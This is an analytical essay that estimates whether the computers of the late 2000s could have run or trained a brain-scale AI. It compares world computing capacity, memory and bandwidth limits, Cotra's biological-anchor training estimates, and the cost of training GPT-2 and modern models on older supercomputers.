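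All of these results depend on treating one instruction as equal to one nerve impulse, but a program needs about five instructions to imitate the effect of one impulse at a synapse. It has to look up which neuron receives the signal, fetch the strength of the synapse, fetch the neuron's voltage, add the two and store the result. Learning, and checking whether the neuron should now fire, would take more instructions.

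A processor can add two nine-digit numbers in a single instruction, while a person needs several seconds and an enormous number of nerve impulses. How many instructions equal one impulse therefore depends on the task. Merkle (1989), in *Brain limits*, had already pointed out that neither MIPS nor megaflops seemed quite appropriate for a brain, and suggested counting synapse operations instead.

IBM's cortex simulations provide a measured basis for converting computing power into impulses. At one spike per second, the rat-scale run had about 1,800 FLOP available per impulse. An earlier, smaller run had about 2,200, based on Modha's figures. At roughly 2,000 FLOP per impulse, the world's general-purpose computers would equal about 30 brains with 10^14 impulses a second each. A more efficient program might do much better, but assuming one instruction per impulse was clearly far too generous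 for the programs people had.

When Fujitsu's K computer was the world's most powerful, Scientific American reported that it computed four times faster than a brain and held ten times as much data. Since the K computer could do about 10^16 FLOP/s, this implies that a brain does about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But in its article on IBM's cat-scale model, Scientific American stated that even the fastest supercomputers couldn't match the brain's overall processing power. Neither kind of claim means much without the underlying estimate of the brain's processing power.

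### Working memory

A program that stores one byte per synapse needs 100 terabytes for a brain with 10^14 synapses and 1,000 terabytes for one with 10^15. Modha reports that the processors in IBM's early simulation had 256 megabytes each. If every processor in BlueGene/L had the same amount, the machine at its largest held about 50 terabytes, half of what 10^14 synapses need. Dawn, the newer Blue Gene that IBM used in 2009, had 144 terabytes, enough for 10^14 synapses.

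One byte per synapse is hard to achieve, however. A byte can store a synapse's strength as one of 256 values, but identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes another 37 bits, nearly five bytes, and a synapse that learns also needs space to record recent activity. IBM's cat-scale model on Dawn used about 16 bytes per synapse. So did a later run that Modha describes, which had 16 trillion synapses on a Blue Gene/Q with 256 terabytes of memory. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would need 1,600 terabytes, the memory of 11 Dawns.

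The world had plenty of memory in total. A hundred thousand PCs with one gigabyte each add up to 100 terabytes, and there were hundreds of millions of PCs. The shortage was within single machines, and a buyer with enough money could have built one with more memory.

Byrnes thinks that counting synapses greatly overstates the memory a mind needs. In 2023 he estimated that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex mostly stores the kind of knowledge that a 2022 language model also had, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities, and that this compresses to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold ten times as much, 10^11 bits or roughly 10 gigabytes. If he is right, a handful of PCs from 2007 could have stored the contents of a mind.

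Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has debated this with Byrnes at length, replies that the most compact way to store knowledge is rarely the fastest way to use it. A program has to do extra computation each time it uses compressed knowledge, and nobody knows how much a mind would require. A program that imitates neurons one by one would still need the 100 terabytes.

### Moving data to the processors

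Computers since the 1940s have kept memory and processors separate. AI work moves so much data between them that engineers call the link the von Neumann bottleneck, as the University of Edinburgh's *Neuromorphic Computing* explains. In a brain, each synapse stores its strength and acts on it, so no data has to travel between separate memory and processors.

Cannell argues that the speed of reading from memory limits the hardware before the speed of arithmetic does. The RTX 4090 graphics card can do about 10^14 operations a second, enough for one brain on the optimistic estimate, but it can read only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. If each operation needs one new byte, because each synapse has its own strength, the card can do only about 10^12 operations a second. Running one brain at full speed would then take about 100 cards instead of one, even if every card had enough memory.

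Graphics cards get round this limit by reusing data. The card fetches a number once and applies it to hundreds of images, sentences or users at the same time. A card running a thousand copies of the same mind could do this too, because the copies would share their synapse strengths until they learned different things. A single mind allows much less reuse, so the limit is most severe when the aim is to run only one.

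Beren (2023), in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, also names low memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic as one of the two main constraints on systems that run on graphics chips, the other being that the chips do only dense operations. A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* gives a geometrical reason for the imbalance: a flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, while its number of outside connections grows with the length of its edge. If so, the problem should get worse as chips pack in more arithmetic, and should have been milder in the slower chips of 2007.

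Rough numbers for BlueGene/L support this. Delivering 10^14 signals a second at one byte each would require each of the machine's roughly 200,000 processors to move 500 megabytes a second. Ordinary memory chips of the time could supply that if the program stored all of a neuron's outgoing connections together, so that the processor could read long stretches of data in order. At 16 bytes per synapse, each processor would need 8 gigabytes a second, which is much harder to supply. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need at least 500 gigabytes a second for each processor, far more than the memory could supply.

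The bandwidth problem reduces the larger world total more, because graphics chips supply nearly all of that total. If their memory bandwidth had been as low relative to their computing speed as the RTX 4090's, a program that couldn't reuse its data would have run at about a hundredth of their rated speed, or 2 × 10^18 operations per second, which is less than the general-purpose computers offered. Signal processors and microcontrollers, the rest of the application-specific hardware, are even less useful because their users can't reprogram them.

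### One building, one company or a million homes

Supercomputers were the best hardware for running a single mind, since their designers had paid for fast links between processors. But there were very few of them, and they were needed for other work. IBM got to use all of Dawn in 2009 partly because the run was a good test of a new machine. Berkeley Lab quotes a Lawrence Livermore official who said that using every node and all the memory gave the nuclear security agency more ways to test the system for faults.

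A large internet company may have had more raw speed than BlueGene/L. All the world's servers and mainframes could together carry out about 1.9 × 10^17 instructions per second. A company with 1% of that capacity would have had 1.9 × 10^15, more than three times as much as BlueGene/L, in perhaps 190,000 machines if each was as fast as a home computer. With one gigabyte each, the machines would have held 190 terabytes. On these figures, such a company could have run a mind that needed 10^15 operations per second, provided the program could tolerate ordinary network equipment, which moves less data than a supercomputer's links. Distances within one building cause almost no delay, but a company with servers spread over several continents would have faced some of the same delays as a network of home PCs.

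Volunteers' PCs had more than enough speed and memory, but the connections between them were very poor. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres. Signals in the brain can cross a synapse in about one millisecond. A simulation that has to exchange spikes between PCs that far apart after every simulated millisecond would run at least 50 times slower than real time. Programmers could reduce the slowdown by using distant machines to simulate brain regions that are slow to signal one another.

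The volume of traffic is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 100,000 PCs hold 10^14 synapses between them and each neuron fires once a second. Then 10^14 signals reach synapses every second, and each needs about five bytes to identify the neuron that sent it. If the connections run at random between the PCs, nearly all the signals cross the network, a total of 5 × 10^14 bytes a second, or 250 times the average traffic on all the world's two-way networks in 2007. Most connections in a real brain are short, so the programmer could keep most of the traffic inside each PC. But even if 99% of the signals never crossed the network, the rest would be two and a half times the world's traffic.

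Simulation software also kept one bit per neuron in memory on every processor, which comes to 12.5 gigabytes for 10^11 neurons, far more than a home PC had in 2007. A program that did the brain's job without imitating neurons might need much less communication, but it would have to split its work into large, nearly independent pieces, as Folding@home does, and there is no evidence that thinking can be divided that way.

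### Running a mind slowly

A computer that is too slow to run a mind at human speed can still run it. If the mind needs 10^17 operations per second and the machine is BlueGene/L at its largest, the slowdown is:

10^17 ÷ (5.6 × 10^14) ≈ 180

One second of thought takes three minutes, and an eight-hour working day takes two months. The week that Carlsmith's example allows for reviewing a scientific paper becomes nearly three and a half years. By the definition of general intelligence used here, such a system falls short on any task with a time limit, including an ordinary conversation. But it could write a good review or prove a theorem for somebody prepared to wait, and it would be odd to call it unintelligent just because it was slow. On this view, hardware that the table rates below one brain could still run a mind, only more slowly, at least where the memory is large enough.

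The reply gets weaker as the slowdown grows. Izhikevich's human-sized model took 50 days to simulate one second, and at that speed a single day of experience would take almost 12,000 years. BlueGene/L would need about seven months to simulate each second of an emulation that requires 10^22 operations per second. At these speeds, machines would break down and projects would lose their funding long before the system could finish a sentence.

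Running a program for longer doesn't make up for missing memory unless the program can keep its synapses in slower storage. Hard disks had plenty of room, but a disk takes about a hundredth of a second to find a piece of data. If 10^11 neurons each fire once a second, the program must look up 10^11 lists of connections per simulated second. A thousand disks, each doing 100 lookups a second, would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, for that one second. Izhikevich's computers processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data, according to TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, but they did so by regenerating the synapses, which doesn't work for a mind that learns.

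The most realistic slow case is a larger version of IBM's cat-scale run. Modha says that simulation, which had about 10 trillion synapses, ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. He also reports that IBM's newer software showed near-perfect weak scaling on the Blue Gene/Q in 2012, which means that a run takes about the same time when the machine and the model grow together. If the older program had scaled equally well, about ten machines like Dawn, joined by equally fast links, could have run 10^14 simple neural connections at the same slowdown. Simulating a day of activity would then have taken three months to three years. Modha expected the largest supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours*.

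## How did the hardware position change from 2000 to 2022?

The world's computing capacity grew about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2007. Over the next fifteen years it grew perhaps twentyfold, if the estimates for 2007 and 2022 are right. The speed of a single chip grew far more in that time. In 2007, only a supercomputer or a large cluster could perform 10^14 operations per second, the optimistic estimate for matching a brain. By 2022, one chip could perform about ten times as many.

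### World totals

| Date | Hardware counted | Operations per second | Brains at 10^15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | General-purpose computers | 2.9 × 10^17 | 290 |
| 2000 | The same plus application-specific chips | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1,800 |
| 2007 | General-purpose computers | 6.4 × 10^18 | 6,400 |
| 2007 | The same plus application-specific chips | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 |
| End of 2015 | All hardware | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 200,000 to 1.5 million |
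| Early 2023 | Graphics chips and TPUs only | 4 × 10^21 (range 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21) | 4 million |

The figures for 2000 and 2007 come from Hilbert and López and measure instructions. The other two are AI Impacts estimates, in FLOP/s, of how much hardware people's spending could have bought. The lower end of the 2015 range is the 2007 total, so it isn't independent evidence about growth after 2007.

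For the last row, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplied each year's spending on GPUs by the speed a dollar bought that year, then subtracted chips that had probably worn out. The best guess assumes that GPUs last six years on average, the low estimate assumes three, and the high estimate assumes that every GPU made since 2010 still exists. TPUs, which Google designs for AI, add less than 1%. The GPU speeds are for 32-bit arithmetic and are probably peak ratings. The spending figures come from market research firms, and AI Impacts couldn't tell exactly what those firms had counted.

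Grace projected the 2015 total forward at 25% growth a year. She found that, at 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the world's hardware would still not match the combined brains of the human population after fifty years. At 10^15, it would match them in 38 to 47 years. She advised readers not to trust projections that long.

For the years up to 2007, people usually quote growth rates of 58% a year for general-purpose computing and 83% for application-specific computing. These are rates per person, according to the text of the *Science* paper that Leitl copied, but Naik (2014) gives them as growth in the world's capacity. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract doesn't mention that the rates are per person. Total capacity grew slightly faster, at 61% and 86% a year, because the population was also growing.

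Combined general-purpose and application-specific computing capacity grew faster in each period, rising 31-fold from 1986 to 1993, 80-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 109-fold from 2000 to 2007. Most of the last increase came from graphics chips. General-purpose growth peaked at 88% in 1998 and averaged about 56% a year from 2000 to 2007, while application-specific capacity doubled every year. Over those seven years, the general-purpose share of the total fell from 16% to 3%.

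Growth then seems to have slowed abruptly. The GPUs in the 2007 inventory could perform about 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second, and AI Impacts' best guess for early 2023 is only 22 times higher. That is growth of 22% a year, or between 14% and 28% across AI Impacts' full range of estimates.

### The missing growth

AI Impacts noticed the slowdown while checking Naik's estimate of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s for February 2014. In a blog post, Grace (2016) tripled the estimate to allow for two more years of growth and multiplied it by a price of $3 per billion FLOP/s. By this calculation, the hardware was worth between 40% and 4,000% of all the wealth in the world. Grace concluded that the estimate was wrong, since people didn't seem to spend nearly enough to buy that much hardware.

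The puzzle remains even without Naik's mistaken allowance for idle machines. If the 2007 total of 2 × 10^20 had kept growing at 86% a year, it would have reached about 1.2 × 10^22 by February 2014, slightly above the bottom of Naik's range. So either growth slowed sharply after 2007 or the 2007 total was too high.

The price of $3 per billion FLOP/s was probably too high, which weakens the cost objection. Hall's graphics cards of 2009 already cost about 25 cents per billion FLOP/s. At that price, 10^22 FLOP/s would cost $2.5 trillion, or about $800 billion a year over three years. That is about 1% of world output instead of 13%, and it falls within AI Impacts' range for world spending on hardware in 2015. The top of Naik's range would still cost about as much as the world produces in a year.

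AI Impacts also assumed that most of the money went on the cheapest computing available. This makes its estimate too high, because much of the money must have paid for screens, disks and slower processors. These opposite errors partly cancel, but nobody could say by how much.

The estimate for 2023 is better evidence that growth really slowed. At 86% a year, the 2007 total would have reached about 3 × 10^24 by then, some 750 times AI Impacts' best guess of 4 × 10^21. To reach only 4 × 10^21 at that rate, capacity would have had to start at about 2.7 × 10^17 in 2007. That is less than a twentieth of the capacity of the general-purpose machines alone, for which the evidence is much firmer, so an overcount in 2007 can't fully explain the apparent slowdown.

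There may well have been an overcount too. The cards Hall priced in 2009 did about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 of 2022 does 8.3 × 10^13, which is an improvement of about 32% a year. If ordinary GPUs improved as fast as these high-end ones, the 22% growth in the world total means that the number of GPUs in use fell by about two thirds between 2007 and 2022. That is hard to believe of an industry that, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), was making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT came out. If the number of GPUs had merely stayed the same, their true capacity in 2007 was about 5.5 × 10^19, a third of the inventory's figure. (Ordinary GPUs may have improved more slowly than expensive ones, which would shrink the discrepancy.)

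Grace's check on the 2007 total is inconclusive. At $5 per billion instructions per second, she valued the world's hardware at about a trillion dollars, or 1.5% of that year's world output, which the world economy could afford. Spread over three years, however, that is more than $330 billion a year, slightly above even the higher estimate of the computer hardware industry's revenue. At the price of Hall's graphics cards, the same computing capacity would have cost only $50 billion.

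AI Impacts suggested that growth slowed because the price of computing was falling more slowly, or because people had cut their spending as extra hardware brought them less benefit. It wasn't sure of either explanation.

### Capacity per person

In 2007 there were about 6.7 billion people, so each person's share of the general-purpose total was roughly 10^9 instructions per second, about what Moravec thought it would take to do the work of one retina. In 2000 the share was about 5 × 10^7 instructions per second, about a twentieth of that.

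There is no matching general-purpose figure for 2022. AI Impacts' estimate for GPUs and TPUs works out to about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for each of 8 billion people, or 500 retinas. Comparing that with the 2007 figure of 10^9 would exaggerate the growth, because the 2007 figure excludes graphics chips. With application-specific chips included, each person's share was about 3 × 10^8 in 2000 and 3 × 10^10 in 2007. It therefore grew a hundredfold in those seven years and 17-fold in the next fifteen.

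Counting graphics chips, about 340,000 people would have had to pool their shares in 2000 to reach 10^14, Moravec's figure for a whole brain. That number fell to about 3,400 in 2007 and 200 in 2022. Without graphics chips, it would have taken about 2 million people in 2000 and 100,000 in 2007.

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* puts the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers of June 2023 at 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 650 million FLOP/s for every person on Earth. That is about 80% of the combined speed of all the general-purpose computers of 2007. The comparison favors the older machines, because the supercomputer ranking uses a demanding test of 64-bit arithmetic, while the 2007 total counts simple instructions.

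### More chips or faster chips?

Most of the growth before 2007 seems to have come from faster machines. According to the figures in the *Science* paper, personal computers' share of general-purpose capacity fell from 86% in 2000 to about 66% in 2007, but their combined capacity rose 17-fold. Even if the number of PCs tripled, the average PC would have become nearly six times as fast.

In MIRI's *Martin Hilbert on the world’s information capacity* (2014), Hilbert reports the same pattern in storage and communication, where better technology added two to six times as much capacity as extra devices did. The number of devices was levelling off at around 20 storage devices and two or three telecommunication subscriptions per person. He doesn't say how much each factor contributed in computing. Phones are the clearest case in which the number of devices mattered more than better technology, since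 there were billions of them and each was slow.

Hall's graphics cards were 200 times as fast as Moravec's rating for a home computer in the same year, and by 2022 a single card was 8,000 times as fast. These multiples compare FLOP with instructions, but they show why the ordinary PC processor stopped being a good guide to how much computing somebody could buy.

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* quotes a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, which found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. The computing power of these systems therefore grew about 2.5 times a year, far faster than the world total.

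### When a single chip reached 10^14 and 10^15

A single graphics chip first passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2017, when Nvidia began selling the V100. It reached that speed only with 16-bit numbers, which have about three significant digits. Google's third-generation TPU reached 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s, also with 16-bit numbers, but Google rented these chips out over the internet instead of selling them.

The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in the second half of 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. It is much slower at higher precision. The Chip Letter gives it a minimum of 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, and 7.56 × 10^14 on its Tensor Cores, which are circuits specialised for the arithmetic in neural networks. The RTX 4090, a card sold to gamers, reached slightly less than 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in 2022. That is close to Moravec's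 figure for a brain, and it came in the decade in which he had expected cheap machines to get there.

Whether the chip's speed at lower precision counts depends on how much precision a mind needs. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for signals at synapses, and if he is right, the 2022 chip passed the central estimate of 10^15. A program that required 64-bit numbers would need about 40 of these chips to reach the same speed.

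Precision matters just as much in comparisons with older machines, since supercomputer ratings traditionally measure 64-bit arithmetic. By that measure, BlueGene/L at its largest equalled about 22 H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses a price of $25,000 per chip in its cost estimates. At that price, the H100s would cost around $540,000, while BlueGene/L cost $290 million. Servers and connections would add to that, but even a total several times higher would be about a hundredth of BlueGene/L's cost. If low precision is acceptable, one H100 has more raw speed than all of BlueGene/L had.

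The largest machines also became faster. The American supercomputer Frontier, which became the world's fastest in 2022, performs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard 64-bit test, about 2,000 times the speed of BlueGene/L. That is twelve times the cautious estimate of 10^17 for matching a brain. It is also slightly above Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 for an emulation that follows every neuron's spikes, but below the corrected figure of 10^19.

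### AI chips since 2022

In 2022 most of the world's GPUs were still in machines for games and everyday computing. Epoch AI's estimates for that year, which cover Nvidia and part of Google's supply, include about 870,000 chips for AI data centres, less than 1% of the number of GPUs the industry was making.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips sold has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It infers each chip designer's sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then converts the chips into H100 equivalents by their peak 8-bit speed, so an older A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

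Nvidia's sales show that the growth came from both more chips and faster ones. Between July and September 2022 it sold about 221,000 AI chips, nearly all of them A100s. In the same quarter of 2025 it sold just over a million. The number of chips rose 4.7-fold and their combined speed rose 32-fold, so the average chip sold was almost seven times as fast.

But the newer chips are also bigger, draw about three times as much power on average, and cost about three times as much. At Epoch's prices, Nvidia's customers spent 14 times as much in the later quarter, and each dollar bought only 2.2 times the speed. Most of the growth therefore came from companies spending more.

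Second Thoughts claims that the supply of AI computing has increased a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Growth of 3.3 times a year would give only about a 120-fold increase in four years. Epoch's data leave out every chip sold before 2022, so comparing a recent total with the first quarter in the series greatly exaggerates the increase.

Growth has slowed since the surge of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, finds that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. According to a Russian news report on Li's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), that year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter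 of 2026. The report explains that running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which newer chips do much better.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 18 million H100 equivalents by late 2025. This roughly matches another of its estimates, that Google's 5 million are about a quarter of the world's total. According to the same analysis, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, whereas in 2007 most computing capacity was scattered through homes and offices.

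*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) reported Epoch's count as about 20 million AI chips. The total is probably higher in H100 equivalents. Epoch's table lists 12.6 million H100 equivalents by June 2025, and 2.6-fold growth over the next year would bring that to about 33 million. At peak 8-bit speed, that many H100s could perform about 7 × 10^22 operations per second, 350 times the larger total for 2007.

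## Could a general intelligence have been trained on late-2000s hardware?

A general intelligence could have been trained on late-2000s hardware only if training took little more computation than a human upbringing and somebody already knew the right method. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in its first three decades. Supercomputers of 2008 could have done that many operations over seven years for about $2 billion. But most estimates of the computation needed for training are at least ten million times higher, far beyond what all the world's computers could have done together.

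### One human upbringing

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the total computation needed to train a "transformative" AI, a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could do that without having the full range of human abilities, so transformative AI isn't quite the same as general intelligence.

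Her simplest estimate is the computation a brain does between birth and the age of about 32, when she supposes that a person reaches peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A machine like Roadrunner, at 10^15 FLOP/s, could run such a brain in real time, so training one would have taken the full 32 years. Starting in 2008 would have been a poor plan, because Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2022, could have done the same arithmetic in ten days and finished 18 years sooner.

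All the general-purpose computers of 2007 had enough combined capacity to do the computation in less than two days at full speed, but they couldn't have worked together on it. Delays between distant home PCs slow such a program at least 50-fold, so 32 years of learning would take at least 1,600 years. If somebody could have connected all the supercomputers in Hilbert and López's inventory, they would have needed about 20 months at full speed.

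The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the total falls to 10^23 FLOP, and BlueGene/L at its largest could have finished in under six years. If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the same machine would have taken about 5,700 years.

Matching the computation in a human childhood would not guarantee a general intelligence. Carey (2018) notes in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that an AI would also need a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data to learn as much as an 18-year-old. AlphaGo Zero learned only to play Go, though its training used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly three times the computation in an 18-year childhood, using Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the brain.

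### Why training may take far more

Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%. AI systems learn from much more experience than people do. She estimated that GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, played for 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution also gives babies a head start, such as a feel for faces and for how objects move. So she multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, a number she called somewhat arbitrary, and got 10^27 FLOP. She then gave less probability to totals that companies could already afford, since a company would probably have trained a transformative model if it were that cheap, and this raised the estimate to 10^28 FLOP.

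She put more weight on estimates that start from the size of the model:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

She assumed a model that does 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of training examples it needs would grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

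The length of a lesson, which Cotra calls the horizon, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares playing a slot machine, which shows the result in a second, with founding a company, which may take ten years. Cotra considered the right horizon her biggest uncertainty. A short horizon is enough if a model can learn long-term planning mostly from short tasks, as a person might learn to write a book mainly by learning to write good sentences.

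The table shows how long the general-purpose computers of 2007 would have needed, assuming they ran at full speed and ignoring the problem of connecting them. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every estimate is too low.

| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight | Time on all general-purpose computers of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, as adjusted | 10^28 | 5% | 50 years |
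| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% | 50,000 years |
| Genome (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 15 million years |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 150 million years |
| Long horizon (9 hours to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% | 500 billion years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 500 trillion years |

Even in the short-horizon estimate, the model gets 10^15 seconds of experience, or about a million human lifetimes. Adding the graphics chips of 2007 would shorten every time in the table by a factor of about 30, but short-horizon training would still take more than 1,500 years.

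The evolution estimate treats the whole history of animals with nervous systems as one training run. Cotra assumed that the typical animal was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with a brain worth 10^4 FLOP/s. About 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Carey describes an earlier calculation by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who started from 10^25 neurons active for a billion years. They assumed 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, for a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's figure is slightly below the bottom of that range. Both calculations cover only the nervous systems, and simulating the animals' environment would take more computation.

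There are good reasons to think that training needs much less than this. Carey expects people to design most of the learning algorithm themselves, so the computer wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search. Cotra adds that nature's populations were probably much larger than the search required, and that luck often decided which animals had offspring. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes the more basic objection that evolution gets information from an animal only through how many descendants it leaves, so a worm that thinks more doesn't provide any more information. If that is right, most of the 10^41 shouldn't be counted as training.

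According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute over Cotra's report, Yudkowsky places the true training requirement somewhere between the computation of a childhood and that of evolution. He also thinks Moravec's forecasts went wrong because Moravec ignored training. That is a little unfair, since Moravec did imagine robots' learning taking place on factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own. But at that ratio, a mind that runs on 10^15 FLOP/s would learn on a 10^18 FLOP/s computer, which would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. All of Cotra's adjusted estimates are at least 300 times higher.

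### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Cotra combined her estimates with forecasts of computer prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and put the chance of transformative AI by 2052 at 50%. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander thinks she was right that progress would come from ever more computation, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

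He mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figures, which he takes from a 2025 review by John Crox, show efficiency tripling each year. Together with the growth in hardware, this made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, and she admitted that she had researched algorithmic progress very little. When Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

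Alexander doesn't think that the choice of biological estimates mattered much. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the medium-horizon estimate would barely change the forecast. (He gives the evolution estimate as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggests that social pressure had more or less fixed the date in advance, so Cotra would have adjusted some other number if this one had come out differently. Alexander replies that she used the only study of algorithmic progress that existed. But Cotra mentions a second one, by Grace, which she chose not to examine in detail. The reader also points out that Cotra later shortened her forecast by changing about five other parts of the model, so she had room to reach an earlier date. This weakens Alexander's defence, though it doesn't prove that social pressure influenced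 her.

The faster rate matters for the late 2000s because Cotra's estimates all assume the algorithms of 2020. At that rate, the algorithms of 2026 would need about 700 times less computation, which would cut the adjusted lifetime estimate to roughly 10^25 FLOP, or less than a month on the general-purpose computers of 2007. If efficiency also tripled every year before 2020, the algorithms of 2008 would have needed about 500,000 times as much computation as those of 2020. Nobody has shown that the rate held for so long, but the estimates clearly depend as much on people's knowledge of algorithms as on hardware.

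### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

An AI system that people have actually built gives a firmer test than an analogy with the brain. dynomight asks whether BlueGene/L could have trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that could write passable text. Four estimates of the computation GPT-2 took range from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and dynomight settles on 10^21. At the machine's speed in November 2005:

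10^21 FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days

No real program keeps a supercomputer at its peak speed for 41 days. In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson assume that a supercomputer of 2012 would run at 25% of its peak speed. At that rate, BlueGene/L would have needed about five and a half months to train GPT-2, or nearly 14 months on the highest estimate. BlueGene/L's speed later doubled, which would have halved those times. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters would have taken up very little of the machine's memory.

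Training text may have been harder to find. A reader of dynomight's post points out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from over 8 million documents, which it selected partly by using votes on Reddit. Reddit was founded only in 2005. Storing 40 gigabytes was easy by then, but nobody had a collection of web pages that so many people had already rated. Researchers could perhaps have used books instead, if they could have digitised enough of them accurately.

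GPT-2 was nowhere near a general intelligence, but it was an early step towards today's far more capable language models. The hardware needed to train it existed more than a decade before it was built.

### A 2026 model at 2008 prices

MIT FutureTech estimates that training a current model such as Claude Opus takes about 10^26 FLOP. To estimate what this would have cost on old hardware, Brown and Fogelson add the costs of building a supercomputer and powering it over its working life, then divide the total by the number of operations it could realistically have done in that time.

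The 2012 estimate uses Titan, a supercomputer that cost $97 million, had a peak speed of 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s and lasted seven years. At 25% of peak, it could have done about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in its lifetime, so training the model would have taken the full lifetimes of 67 Titans. Including about $30 million of electricity for each machine, the total is about $12 billion in today's money. Training the same model in 2026 on rented H100 chips, running at 40% of peak, costs about $105 million.

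By the same method, Roadrunner could have done 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in seven years at 25% of its peak speed. Training would therefore have taken about 1,800 Roadrunners. At $100 million each, they would have cost $180 billion before electricity, or roughly $270 billion in today's money. Electricity would have added only about 30%, even if each machine had used as much power as Titan. Carey estimates that the United States could spend about 1% of its annual output, or $200 billion in 2018, on a single AI project, as it did on the Manhattan Project.

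A superpower could conceivably have paid for this much computation, but the machines to do it didn't exist. At 25% of full speed, all the supercomputers in the 2007 inventory together would have taken more than 650 years to do 10^26 FLOP, and all the general-purpose computers in the world would have taken two years.

Working backwards from the 2012 price gives lower figures. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, but that since about 2008 the same growth had taken 10 to 16 years. The faster rate puts the 2008 price at $120 billion in today's money, and the slower rates put it at $20 billion to $30 billion.

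If Hall's $500 graphics cards of 2009 also lasted seven years and ran at 25% of their peak, about 900,000 of them, costing about $450 million, could have done the training. The computers to hold them, the connections between them and the electricity would have added a lot to the cost, and few home graphics cards would survive seven years of constant work. Even so, a buyer who knew that this kind of training suits graphics chips could probably have paid far less than the Roadrunner price.

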